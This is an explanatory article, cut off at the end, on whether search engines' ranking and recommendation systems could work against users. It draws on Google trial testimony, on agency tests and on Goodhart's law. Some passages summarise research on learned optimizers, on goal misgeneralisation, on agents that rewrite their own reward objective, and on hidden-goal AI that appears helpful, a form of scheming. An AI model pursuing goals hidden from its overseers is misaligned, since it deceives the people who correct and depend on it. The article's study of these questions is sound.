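# Could a search engine's ranking and recommendation systems work against their users?

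## How does a search engine decide what to show?

A search engine takes a query and returns a page of results from a far larger collection. Google and Microsoft's Bing search the open web, while Amazon and other shops search their own catalogues. Ranking is choosing the results for a query and putting them in order. Most search services also make recommendations, which are suggestions users didn't ask for, such as a next query, a feed of articles or a row of related products. A computer can't directly observe whether a page helped the person who read it, so companies record things that tend to go along with help, such as clicks, return visits and paid reviewers' ratings, and tune their ranking and recommendation systems to increase them. The quantity a company tunes a system to increase is the system's objective, and it is a proxy when it stands in for something harder to measure. This tuning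 has made search very useful, but it also raises the question of whether a system could steer people against their own interests without anyone at the company wanting that.

Much of what outsiders know in detail about how a large search engine works comes from one lawsuit. The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in 2020 over its monopoly in search. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against the company in 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025. During the case, Google's engineers testified and both sides put internal documents into evidence, so Google is the search engine outsiders can describe best.

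### From the index to the results page

By the time someone types "headache every day", Google has already done much of the work. According to Mehta in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Google's programs crawl trillions of web pages, and the company scores each page so that it can leave out spam and other pages of no value. The rest go into an index, which, like the index at the back of a book, lists the pages on which each word occurs.

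Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president in charge of search quality, described the next steps under cross-examination in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). The system looks for pages that appear on the lists for all the words in the query. A simple query can match ten million pages, too many to examine in a fraction of a second, so Google sorts the lists to put likely good pages near the front and stops after collecting some tens of thousands. A round of scoring that takes little computation cuts those to several hundred. Models that need more computation then adjust the scores near the top. One of them, RankBrain, needs so much that Google applies it only to the top 20 or 30 pages.

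The scores come from signals, which are numbers that describe a page or its fit to the query. Hyung-Jin Kim, a Google engineer, named three fundamental signals in an interview published as the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). They are anchors, the links to a page from other pages; body, the words on the page; and clicks, which Kim defined by how long past users stayed on a page before returning to the results. Together they make up most of the page's topicality score, which measures how closely the page relates to the query. A separate quality score measures how trustworthy the page is and mostly stays the same from one query to the next. Kim started the team behind the quality score about 17 years before the interview, when "content farms" were paying students 50 cents an article to write thousands of articles on every topic.

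Nayak put the number of raw signals at over 100 in another interview from the case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), and gave the rule for combining them. Each top-level signal *T* is a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals *s*:

*T* = *w*₁ log *s*₁ + *w*₂ log *s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ log *s*ₙ

With logarithms, doubling a raw signal adds the same amount to the total whatever its starting value, so a page does not automatically outrank all others because it has an enormous number of links. Google then merges the top-level signals into one final score and sorts the pages by it. Further components, which the engineers call twiddlers, re-rank the results that the system has already selected.

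That produces the familiar list of links. The rest of the page (maps, panels of facts, question boxes) comes from other systems, each with its own ranking, and a program named Tangram, formerly Tetris, arranges everything on the page. Some boxes get a lot of individual attention. Kim described "tons of work" on the curves and thresholds for the box that offers help to people whose searches suggest they may be suicidal.

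Search engines choose advertisements separately. Advertisers bid on queries, and an auction for each search determines which ads appear and what an advertiser pays when someone clicks. The auction broadly favours ads with a high bid and a good chance of a click, since these earn the search engine the most. A clinic or a painkiller brand can therefore pay for a place on the headache page, though not among the organic (unpaid) results. Mehta ordered Google to disclose material changes to its auctions so that it could not raise prices by adjusting them in secret.

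### The record of clicks

Google's best-known click signal is Navboost, which dates from about 2005. Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals* quotes former Google engineer Eric Lehman's testimony that "It's just a big table". The table records how many clicks each document got for each query over 13 months of searches. Google keeps separate versions for different places and for phones and desktops. A government lawyer read Nayak an internal newsletter from 2014 that showed why. People who typed "Norton Pub" on a desktop computer meant a publishing company, while people on phones wanted a pub. The phone users' favourite results were about a pub in Rochester, New York, and were little use to people elsewhere.

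Google could learn this from clicks, without anyone writing a rule about Norton. A companion table, Glue, does the same job for the rest of the page, using hovers, scrolls and swipes as well as clicks. It helps Google decide whether to show a box and where to put it. A faster version, Instant Glue, covers only the last 24 hours and has a delay of about ten minutes, according to trial documents in Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*.

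Clicks are a flawed signal, though, because people can only click on what they see. Nayak recalled an early signal that divided the number of clicks on a link by the number of times Google had shown it. For a query like "currency conversion", the first link had a high ratio partly because it was first. Using that ratio in the ranking would have kept it there even if the second link was better. A Google engineer rebuilt the signal to account for position.

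It is less clear how much of the ranking depends on predicting clicks. Nayak said in the 2025 interview that Google avoids simply predicting them, because they are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for a good experience. An internal presentation, *Unified Click Prediction*, also acknowledges that showing people what they want to click is not the ultimate goal and would promote clickbait, but it says that doing so comes close to the goal. It sets out a strategy of predicting clicks, boosting the results likely to get them, and then patching up problems with quality and relevance, which it says Google had done for years. The two accounts can both be true, because Nayak said only that Google avoids "simply" predicting clicks. On either account, clicks strongly influence the ranking, and Google relies on other measures to correct the resulting errors.

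### Hand-set and learned signals

Kim said that engineers craft almost every signal by hand, apart from RankBrain and DeepRank, which are learned models: programs whose internal settings come out of training on data. That sounds more manual than it is. To make a signal, an engineer typically takes some raw measurement *x* and passes it through an S-shaped curve such as

*f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*x* − *m*)))

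where *m* is the midpoint, at which the signal is half on, and *k* sets how sharply it switches. In the extreme case the engineer picks the midpoint by eye. For most signals, Kim said, Google fits the curve by regression, a standard statistical method, using page content, user clicks and the labels that human raters supply. So clicks shape many of the hand-set signals too. What the engineers keep is the ability to read the curve, and to know what to fix when something breaks. Kim contrasted this with Microsoft, which in Kim's account builds complex learned systems that are harder to repair.

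Kim's statement calls for some caution because Kim was speaking to an expert witness for Google, with Google's lawyers on the call, while the company was arguing that sharing its data would let rivals copy years of careful engineering. "Almost every signal" also refers to the number of signals, and a few signals can have much of the influence on ranking. Mehta's opinion places a learned model, RankEmbed, among the top-level signals. RankEmbed turns queries and pages into points in a mathematical space and finds pages close to the query, so it can find a good page that lacks the query's exact words. Google trained it on a hundredth of the data used for earlier ranking models and got better results.

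RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed all learn in part from logs of queries and clicks, and Google then adjusts them with rater scores. Nayak testified in 2023 that leaving the entire ranking to such models would be risky because it "makes it very hard to control". By January 2025, Nayak said, Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with a larger role for large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. Google published documentation on its AI search features in November 2026. *Google's New Documentation Reveals How AI Search Selects and Ranks Web Pages* (Petrarca, 2026) reported that these features run a customised version of Google's Gemini model alongside the traditional ranking and quality systems. The readable curves that Kim described therefore account for less of what a user sees than they did before.

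### Raters, experiments and launches

Google changes this system thousands of times a year, and the way it chooses the changes is a second layer of optimisation.

Google's main measure of the quality of its results is a rater score called IS, for information satisfaction. About 16,000 people around the world judge search results for Google, following public guidelines. The score runs from 0 to 100, and Nayak told the court that removing all of Wikipedia from the index would lower it by about half a point.

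An engineer with an idea, say to rank hospital websites higher for queries about symptoms, runs the altered system on a fixed set of perhaps 15,000 queries. Raters have already marked most of the results, so Google sends them only the new ones. The engineer then compares the altered system's IS score with the old system's. This is cheap and needs little or no approval, so engineers do it constantly. In a slower test, raters see the old and new results side by side and say which they prefer.

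The next stage is live experiments on real users. The standard form is the A/B test, which shows two versions of a service to randomly chosen groups and compares what they do. Google also mixes the results of both versions into a single list and uses clicks to judge which version supplied the better ones. In 2017 it used this method to test cutting Navboost's memory from 18 months of clicks to 13, found no meaningful change in quality and made the cut. Google has said that its live tests measure, among other things, whether people click on a new feature, whether they scroll past it and whether it slows the page. An internal slide from 2016 also lists "position weighted long clicks", which are clicks that lead to a long stay, adjusted for the link's position.

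*Google leak*, an analysis by the search consultancy Resoneo, cites Google's published figures for 2022: 894,660 search quality tests, 148,038 side-by-side tests and 13,280 live experiments. In 2019, Google ran more than 17,000 live experiments and released about 3,600 changes. Managers decide whether to release each change based on the rater results, the live results, and the change's speed, complexity and computing needs. A measurement they use for this decision is called a launch metric.

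Google uses raters partly to correct for flaws in click data, but raters have limits too. An internal Google presentation warned that "performance that rocks metrics may not impress users," because a user may have years of experience with a subject that a rater has only a few minutes to grasp. Nayak agreed that this could be true of individual users but said the raters' IS score tracks helpfulness in aggregate, citing company experiments in which people searched more when the score rose. Those experiments support his claim, but they assume that people search more when results are more helpful.

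The launch process could allow unintended steering because managers can approve a change without anyone understanding its effects. Suppose a change happened to keep worried people reading about their symptoms for longer. Long clicks would rise, and if raters saw nothing wrong with the pages, managers would have good numbers and no obvious reason to reject the change. The engineer who proposed it might have had a completely different aim. This could happen even if every curve in the system were readable.

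### What the recommendation parts optimise

Less is public about suggested queries and recommendations than about search results. Suggested queries are mainly completions that appear as someone types, which draw heavily on other people's searches, and boxes of related questions on the results page. Google logs clicks and hovers on the related questions in the data behind Glue, so engagement has some effect on their placement. Google's article feed, Discover, appears before any query, so it has to rely on what a person has read or searched for before. Shops commonly pick related products from records of what customers viewed or bought together, which brings the objective close to sales. The redacted public versions of the two engineer interviews don't include an objective for suggested queries or the feed.

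AI answers are the newest part of search. AI Overviews are short generated summaries above the results. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how AI Mode uses a Gemini model to split one query into many searches and write a single response with links. Google tests AI Overviews with the same rater programme and side-by-side comparisons as the rest of search. It also says that clicks from pages with an Overview are "higher quality" because people are more likely to spend longer on the sites they visit. Time on a site is an ambiguous measure, since people can also stay longer because they are still looking for an answer.

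### Three meanings of users' interests

Whether any of this works against users depends on what counts as their interests, and the headache query shows how widely the possible definitions can differ. Suppose the person who typed it has been taking ibuprofen most days for months.

The user clicks a page with a headline about the warning signs of a brain tumour. They are frightened, and they read all of it. The system logs this as a long click, which is as good a result as it can record.

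If asked the next morning, after time to reflect, they would probably say that the tumour page was a mistake and that they had wanted a calm account of the common causes, with advice on which painkiller works best.

A page that would leave users better off may be one they would not choose even after careful thought. For example, in people prone to headaches, taking ordinary painkillers on 15 or more days a month can itself cause near-daily headaches, and the pain often gets worse for a while after they stop. Someone who is sure that only the tablets are helping could read a page explaining this carefully and still reject it.

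Navboost and the live experiments mostly measure the first of these. Rater scores are meant to come closer to the second, because a stranger tries to imagine what a typical user would want. Neither clicks nor rater scores measure the third, since they don't record whether the headaches stopped.

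## In what sense could a ranking system have a goal of its own?

If a search engine kept putting the tumour page first because frightened people stayed on it for so long, it would be natural to say that the engine "wants" long visits. That could mean several things, some of which are much easier to show than others.

### Four uses of the word

The training objective is the easiest goal to find, because engineers write it into the training program, where anyone with access to the code can read it.

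The company's wider loop of engineers, A/B tests and launches has a target too, which is whatever the launch metrics measure. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, set out the two levels for a model that ranks videos on YouTube, which Google owns. In simplified form:

*θ*(Φ) = the *θ* that minimises *L*(*θ*, Φ)

best Φ = the Φ that maximises *M*(*θ*(Φ))

Here *θ* is the model's internal settings and *L* is its training error. Φ is everything the engineers choose, including the model's structure and the reward it learns from, and *M* is the set of business metrics the company measures in live experiments. The training program picks *θ*, while people have traditionally picked Φ by trying one configuration after another. The two levels can conflict. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may get better at earning a badly defined reward while its users become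 less satisfied.

A learned model might also have an internal goal that nobody wrote down. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the word "optimizer" only for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans and picks ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer in this sense, because its designer looked for a shape that would keep water in, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Most trained networks probably don't either. But training could produce a network that does, and its internal objective would then be whatever happened to work during training. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who care about other things and sometimes decide not to have children.

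Finally, people ascribe goals to a system because doing so helps them predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. Someone who takes it treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. A publisher who assumes that Google's ranking system wants long visits may predict its rankings quite well, even if nothing in the system resembles a desire.

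### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition is meant to separate agents from things that merely happen to produce a result. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but it isn't an agent because it won't adjust if someone widens the pipe.

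Their main example is a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and can head left or right. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slides the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Heading right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, heading left becomes the 70% choice, and a mouse that is after cheese will learn to switch. The full test goes like this:

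1. List the variables (the mouse's choice, where it ends up, whether it gets cheese) and the rule that produces each one.
2. Change one of those rules, let the system learn about the change, and see whether its way of choosing changes.
3. Repeat this with the choice disconnected from its effects. An agent should now have no reason to adapt. If the system adapts anyway, something other than the consequences is driving it.
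4. Disconnect the outcomes from each other to find out which one matters for its own sake. If position no longer affects the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so position was only a means.

Suppose a search engine's choice is which page to rank first, and the outcome is long clicks. People's habits then change, so that they stay longer on calm pages about headaches and quickly leave alarming ones.

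A fixed ranking formula fails the test because it will always give the tumour page the same score. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat, which won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room.

Navboost, Google's table of past clicks, is harder to classify. The formula that uses it could stay the same while the table slowly filled up with long clicks on calm pages, and the ranking would shift toward those pages. Whether the system has adapted depends on whether the table is part of it or an input to it. The test can't settle this, because its results depend on which variables the modeller includes.

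A ranker retrained on clicks would change its ordering too, but it may fail at step 3. Suppose the company shuffled the results before showing them, so the ranker's order had no effect. A model trained only to predict clicks would still learn that people now prefer calm pages, because it learns from what people click and not from the effects of its ordering. Its accurate predictions lead to more clicks because engineers chose to sort pages by them.

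Reinforcement learning is different because the recommender learns from the reward that follows its own choices. If the company shuffled all the recommendations, every choice would bring the same reward on average, and the recommender would have nothing to adapt to. It therefore passes the test for being an agent. Depending on how engineers build it, its training may even adapt to the way recommendations change people's opinions. But Kenton and colleagues add that the agent here is the training process, and usually not the trained model, which stops adapting once its settings are frozen.

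The company's whole testing loop can meet the test for having a goal even if every signal inside it is a hand-set formula. Once people's habits changed, versions that favoured calm pages would win A/B tests, and managers would release them. If the experiments never reached users, the two groups would show no difference, and nobody would have a reason to prefer either version.

Step 4 gives a way to find the loop's final target. Suppose long clicks stopped tracking helpfulness. If managers kept approving changes that raised long clicks, those clicks would be the final target, whatever the company said about its mission. If managers noticed and replaced the metric, the target would be something the metric was meant to serve, such as usefulness or revenue. Google's engineers did replace one flawed measure, the early click ratio that favoured whatever was already at the top. That flaw was fairly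 easy to spot. A gap between long clicks and what people would endorse the next morning would be harder to notice.

People do most of the adapting in such a loop, but companies have automated parts of it for years. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) reports dozens of optimisations at Facebook in which a statistical method used the results of earlier randomised experiments to choose the next settings to try. One of these tuned a ranking system. On parts of YouTube, AI agents built on Google's Gemini models now propose changes, train the altered models and run the live experiments. They complete roughly a hundred experiments a week, compared with between one and ten for engineers. In one case the loop changed the training objective itself, when the agents rewrote the reward that the ranking model learns from. They added a signal for whether a user was actively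 engaging with the site, and a YouTube-wide metric rose by 0.05%.

Engineers at YouTube still supply the initial idea and review the metrics at the end. Other companies give people different roles. In *AutoLR* (2026), engineers decide which changes enter an A/B test and which go out to everyone. In *A/B Agent* (2026), human experts can block a change that poses a system-level risk, but the agent judges its benefits. These are recommendation systems, so they show what a search company could do but aren't evidence of what Google does with web results.

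### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

A second test gives a number instead of a yes or no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes Dennett's idea literally and measures how much it helps to assume that a system is pursuing a particular goal. In the paper's version of the mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

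1. Choose a candidate goal, in this case getting the cheese.
2. Describe how a mouse with that goal would behave at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect, while keeping its behaviour as random as that level allows.
3. Pick the description that best predicts the real mouse, which is the one that heads for the cheese 80% of the time.
4. Compare its predictions with those of a coin toss, using the average logarithm of the probability that each gave to what the mouse actually did.

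The result is

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum here, while one that moved at random would score zero, as would any system that couldn't affect the outcome. In a small simulated grid, MacDermott and colleagues also found that the score for the intended goal fell when they made the goal easier to reach, since an easy success is weak evidence that anything was aiming at it. Many successes in search are easy. For example, someone who types the name of their bank will click on the bank's website under almost any sensible ranking, so we learn very little from that click about whether the ranking system has a goal.

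The two tests can give different results for a fixed formula. If engineers tuned a formula until its rankings closely matched what earned long clicks, "it maximises long clicks" would predict those rankings well, so the formula could score highly even though it can't adapt. The score describes behaviour only under the conditions tested. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that changing those conditions, as in *Discovering Agents*, might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behaviour.

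The measure is also hard to use on a real search engine. The calculation requires running different policies and seeing what happens, so logs aren't enough. Google can do that with live experiments, but outsiders generally can't. The computation may also be impractical for a large system, and the score can be misleadingly low if the system is aiming at something nobody thought to measure.

### A badly chosen objective or a wrongly learned goal

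A system can end up working towards the wrong thing in two ways, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. In misspecification, people give the system an objective that is a poor proxy for what they intended. In misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal from its training, which can happen even when the objective was right.

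The standard example of a wrongly learned goal comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained a program to play a video game in which it was rewarded only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, even though the reward had been correct throughout. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

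The headache case is mostly the result of a badly chosen objective. If a model predicted that people would stay on the tumour page, and they did, it had learned correctly. But long clicks were a poor measure of what the user wanted, and a better model trained on the same clicks would have the same fault.

A search system could also learn the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines this problem for any learned system, including those trained without reinforcement learning. Suppose a ranker learned to favour pages with many subheadings, because careful writers used them and readers stayed. If spammers then filled their pages with subheadings, the ranker would promote spam that readers quickly left. Retraining on those short visits should correct the mistake, at least for common queries. Retraining would not correct a bad objective, because the new data would be judged by the same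 definition of success.

This reassurance is weaker for the large language models now entering search, because companies train them in several stages with different objectives. Researchers are still working out how goals carry over from one stage to the next. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this question in a toy setting.

### Does talk of goals hide the people responsible?

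One objection is that a ranking system's "goal" is a metaphor, and a convenient one for the company. Saying "the algorithm favours alarming pages" leaves out the engineer who chose to count long clicks and the manager who approved the launch. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) discusses this worry as "sociotechnical blindness", Johnson and Verdicchio's term for the belief that AI systems came to be as they are without human intervention. The worry is fair, since even in YouTube's automated loop, the agents work from written instructions that list the metrics in order of importance.

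Chan and colleagues reply that agency and responsibility are separate. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee can act independently. They also think that denying that these systems have any agency encourages the false belief that developers fully control what their systems do.

The loop is worth taking seriously whether or not we call it an agent. Selection can push steadily towards an outcome without any mind aiming at it, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic because the susceptible ones die. Suppose that over some years a search company released 100 changes that each happened to raise the time people spent on alarming pages by 0.1%. Together they would raise it by about 10%, though each change would have looked too small to discuss. The people who approved the changes would still be responsible for the result,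 even though none of them decided on it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no test can reveal a goal as an objective property of a system. A test can only show how well a particular model of goals fits the system. They point out that a mouse may behave the same way whether it wants cheese in general, this piece of cheese or relief from hunger, so it is unclear which it wants. Similarly, long clicks, return visits and revenue often rise together, so a search engine's behaviour may fit all three goals equally well.

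They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' raw weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is weak evidence about large models, because the networks and tasks were artificial and there are other ways to look inside a model. But their main argument, which doesn't depend on this result, is a good reason to treat the scores as summaries of how a system behaves under stated conditions.

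### What would show a goal in the software itself

To show that the ranking software has a goal of its own, researchers would need evidence that its training and the people around it can't explain. They would have to freeze a trained model and prevent engineers from adjusting it. They could then run it in a simulated search service, change what its results lead to, and give it information about the change, for instance through a user's recent history. A model with its own goal should find a new way to reach the same outcome without retraining. It should also keep pursuing that outcome when doing so lowers its score on its training objective, because otherwise that objective explains the behaviour just as well.

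A ranking system's behaviour alone would still leave doubt about whether it has a goal of its own. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a system with the wrong goal may look helpful because looking helpful serves that goal, and that claims of AI scheming are hard to interpret without clear hypotheses, controls or an account of the mechanism. For a ranker, such an account would mean finding where the model represents the outcome and showing that altering that representation changes its rankings in the expected way. The hand-set curves, click tables and learned scoring models that Google's engineers described during the court case can be explained without a goal. A language model that plans a series of searches before it answers is more likely to have one.

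## Why do clicks and engagement differ from what users want?

A search engine can serve people badly without having a goal of its own if it optimises a poor proxy for what they want. Optimising a proxy can also make it worse, an effect economists call Goodhart's law. In a 1975 passage on monetary policy, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the law and Marilyn Strathern popularised it.

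### How a good measure goes bad

*Embedded Agency* lists four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for, taken from a 2018 paper by Manheim and Garrabrant, and search has examples of each. In the regressional version, the measure is only partly correlated with the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who can't play, and an engine that picks pages by clicks will get some that merely have good headlines. In the extremal version, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure worked. Among ordinary pages, a longer visit may well mean a more helpful page, but the longest visits may go to pages that make readers scroll past ten paragraphs to find the answer.

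In the causal version, someone raises the measure without affecting what it was supposed to reflect. In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe a test on more than 12 million users of Microsoft's MSN portal. Opening search results in a new tab raised clicks per user by 5%, though the results were no better. They also note that a team can easily get more clicks on a feature by making it bigger, but those clicks often come from elsewhere on the page.

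Clicks can also differ from what users want because other people learn what a system measures and exploit it. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) gives a simple account using headlines. Honest publishers choose their most clickable headline from the true ones, while dishonest publishers choose from every headline they can think of, so the most clickable headlines are false more often than average. Readers learn to discount headlines that sound too interesting, but they keep clicking because some of them are true.

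El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from optimising a measure depends on how far the measure can differ from the goal in rare cases. Suppose each page has a usefulness score from 0 to 10, and its click score is its usefulness plus or minus an adjustment for its headline. If headlines never change the score by more than 1 point, the page with the highest click score can be at most 2 points less useful than the best page. But if a few headlines add 20 points, those pages will take the top places even if they are worthless. A search engine that chooses from millions of pages is likely to find such headlines if there are any. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal.

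Clicks also depend on a page's position, so a feedback loop can keep the top results on top, as with Google's early click signal. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, include this loop in their model of an online platform. Suppose that 60% of people look at the first result for a headache query and 30% look at the second. The tumour page is first and 25% of those who look at it click, while the calm page is second and 30% click. The tumour page then gets 15 clicks per 100 searches and the calm page gets 9, so ranking by raw clicks leaves the less appealing page on top.

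Dividing clicks by the number of people who looked at each result would solve this, but it wouldn't remove the effect of the headline. If a more frightening title raised the tumour page's rate to 40%, that page would still rank higher. Counting only long clicks would filter out some misleading headlines, but not this one, because frightened people stay and read.

### When people choose things they don't want

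A company could fix all of these measurement problems and still misjudge what its users want, because people sometimes choose things they don't want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell whether the guest loves chips and wants more, or hopes someone will move the bowl. In the paper's model, the company wants its users to be as well off as possible, but it can only see how long they stay.

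Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's preferences count as the real ones. The user goes through items one at a time. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The content has three properties:

- its value, *v*, is the average benefit the reflective self gets from each item while still interested;
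- its span, *q*, is the chance after each item that the reflective self is still interested;
- its moreishness, *p*, is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.

Each item also costs *W*, the worth of whatever else the user could be doing. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. Impulse then keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which is a pure loss of *W*. Adding the two parts together gives

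items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the expected net benefit is negative. Here are some invented cases with *W* = 1.

| Content | *v* | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 3 | 0.833 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
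| Somewhat moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Very moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 (stays away) |
| Drawn out | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Suppose the company starts with ordinary content. Making it interesting for longer and making it somewhat moreish both lengthen visits from five items to six, so an A/B test of visit length gives the same result for both changes, though the first helps users and the second hurts them. If the company keeps adding moreishness, visits lengthen until users suddenly quit. Visits are longest just before users quit, when the net benefit to them has fallen to zero.

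Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the most beneficial, it must be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value, or both. The second case is especially relevant to search. Raghavan (2022), in a plain-language summary of *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrates it with someone looking for a tutorial video. One short, clear video would solve the problem, but a series of confusing ones takes much longer to get through, so engagement rises while the benefit falls, as with the drawn-out content in the table.

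Engagement is a fairly safe target if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Suppose values lie between 2.9 and 3.1, moreishness is never above 0.05, and the best content holds people for five items. Then, according to the paper's formula, users lose at most about 1.2 out of a possible benefit of about 10. Pages in a search seldom have about the same value, since people need a ranking because some pages are much better than others.

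A results page also differs from a feed because users pick from a list, and Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to cover this. Every extra option gives the reflective self more to choose from, but it may also tempt the impulsive self. If each of ten links has a 10% chance of doing so, there is a 65% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A company that maximises engagement will therefore tend to offer more options than is best for users, although the paper includes a counterexample.

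The model is limited because its users never form habits and can predict how much a visit will benefit them. It also equates what is good for users with what they would choose on reflection, but the person taking ibuprofen every day might reflect carefully and still reject the page that would help.

### A good answer ends the search

Engagement is also hard to interpret in web search because people can stop searching once they have a good answer, such as why their head hurts. Fewer queries can therefore mean better service, but they can also mean that people gave up.

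A bug in a Bing experiment once gave users very poor results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked better next to worse organic results. Bing's top executives were aiming for a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so by these measures the bug looked like a success. The engineers pointed out that if such short-term numbers really tracked the company's long-term goals, Bing should make its results worse on purpose. They expected that poor results would eventually drive users away.

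A rise in queries is therefore hard to interpret, and Google's managers have also argued about query counts. Nayak testified that people search more when rater scores go up, which is the opposite of the pattern at Bing. Both can happen, because good results encourage people to ask new questions and bad results make them repeat old ones.

To separate the two, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

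queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Experimenters set the number of users in each group of an A/B test, so they can't use that number to judge which version is better. Queries per session should fall, as long as people still complete their tasks, and sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back more often. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key measure in judging experiments. The engineers would have preferred to count tasks per user, but they had no good way to tell where one task ended and another began. They also advised against judging changes by revenue per user without other constraints.

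Suppose the average person has 10 search sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries in total. A change then worsens the results, so people need 2.4 queries per session but have only 9.5 sessions, which makes 22.8 queries. A manager who looked only at total queries would see 14% growth and miss the 5% fall in sessions.

### How long it takes people to leave

*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes an experiment that deliberately made search results worse to see what would happen. It involved 2.2 million users of a large search engine in the US. The researchers don't name the engine, but they did the work at Microsoft. For 47 days in early 2011, about half of these users got results from an older, less accurate ranking program.

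Queries per session rose by more than 2% on the first day. Sessions per user also rose for the first three days, then began to fall, and the drop took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. If the company had stopped the test after three days, the worse program would have looked better on both measures. Sessions per user may have risen at first because someone who gives up and tries again an hour later counts as having two sessions.

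The average effect was small because most people look only at the top three results, which often stayed the same. So the researchers also picked out about 5,000 people in each group who first made one of the badly affected queries after the third week. Among those who got the worse results, sessions soon fell by 5%, and at the worst point by 20%. These users made more queries for about a week, then began to trust the engine only with easy searches. The share of their queries meant to find a known site, such as Facebook, rose from about 40% to as much as 64%. Because easy queries usually get a click, the proportion of queries that led to a click dropped at first but then recovered, which would have misled anyone watching only that number into thinking the problem had gone away.

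Most changes are far less drastic than this one, so sessions per user is hard to rely on. In their 2014 paper, Kohavi and colleagues say that few experiments change it significantly and that even Bing doesn't have enough traffic to measure it very precisely. Successful changes at Bing typically improve key metrics by between 0.1% and 1%. A 0.1% drop in visits would probably go undetected, though sessions per user can reveal a disaster or a real improvement. In a test on 3.8 million affected users, Bing blocked malware that was adding extra ads to its results pages. People found results faster and came back more often, and revenue rose.

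### What if a search engine maximised time?

Germano and Lovo (2026), in *When Social Learning meets Machine Learning*, model a search engine that maximises the time people spend on the websites it sends them to, a quantity close to Google's long clicks. A user's enjoyment of a page is

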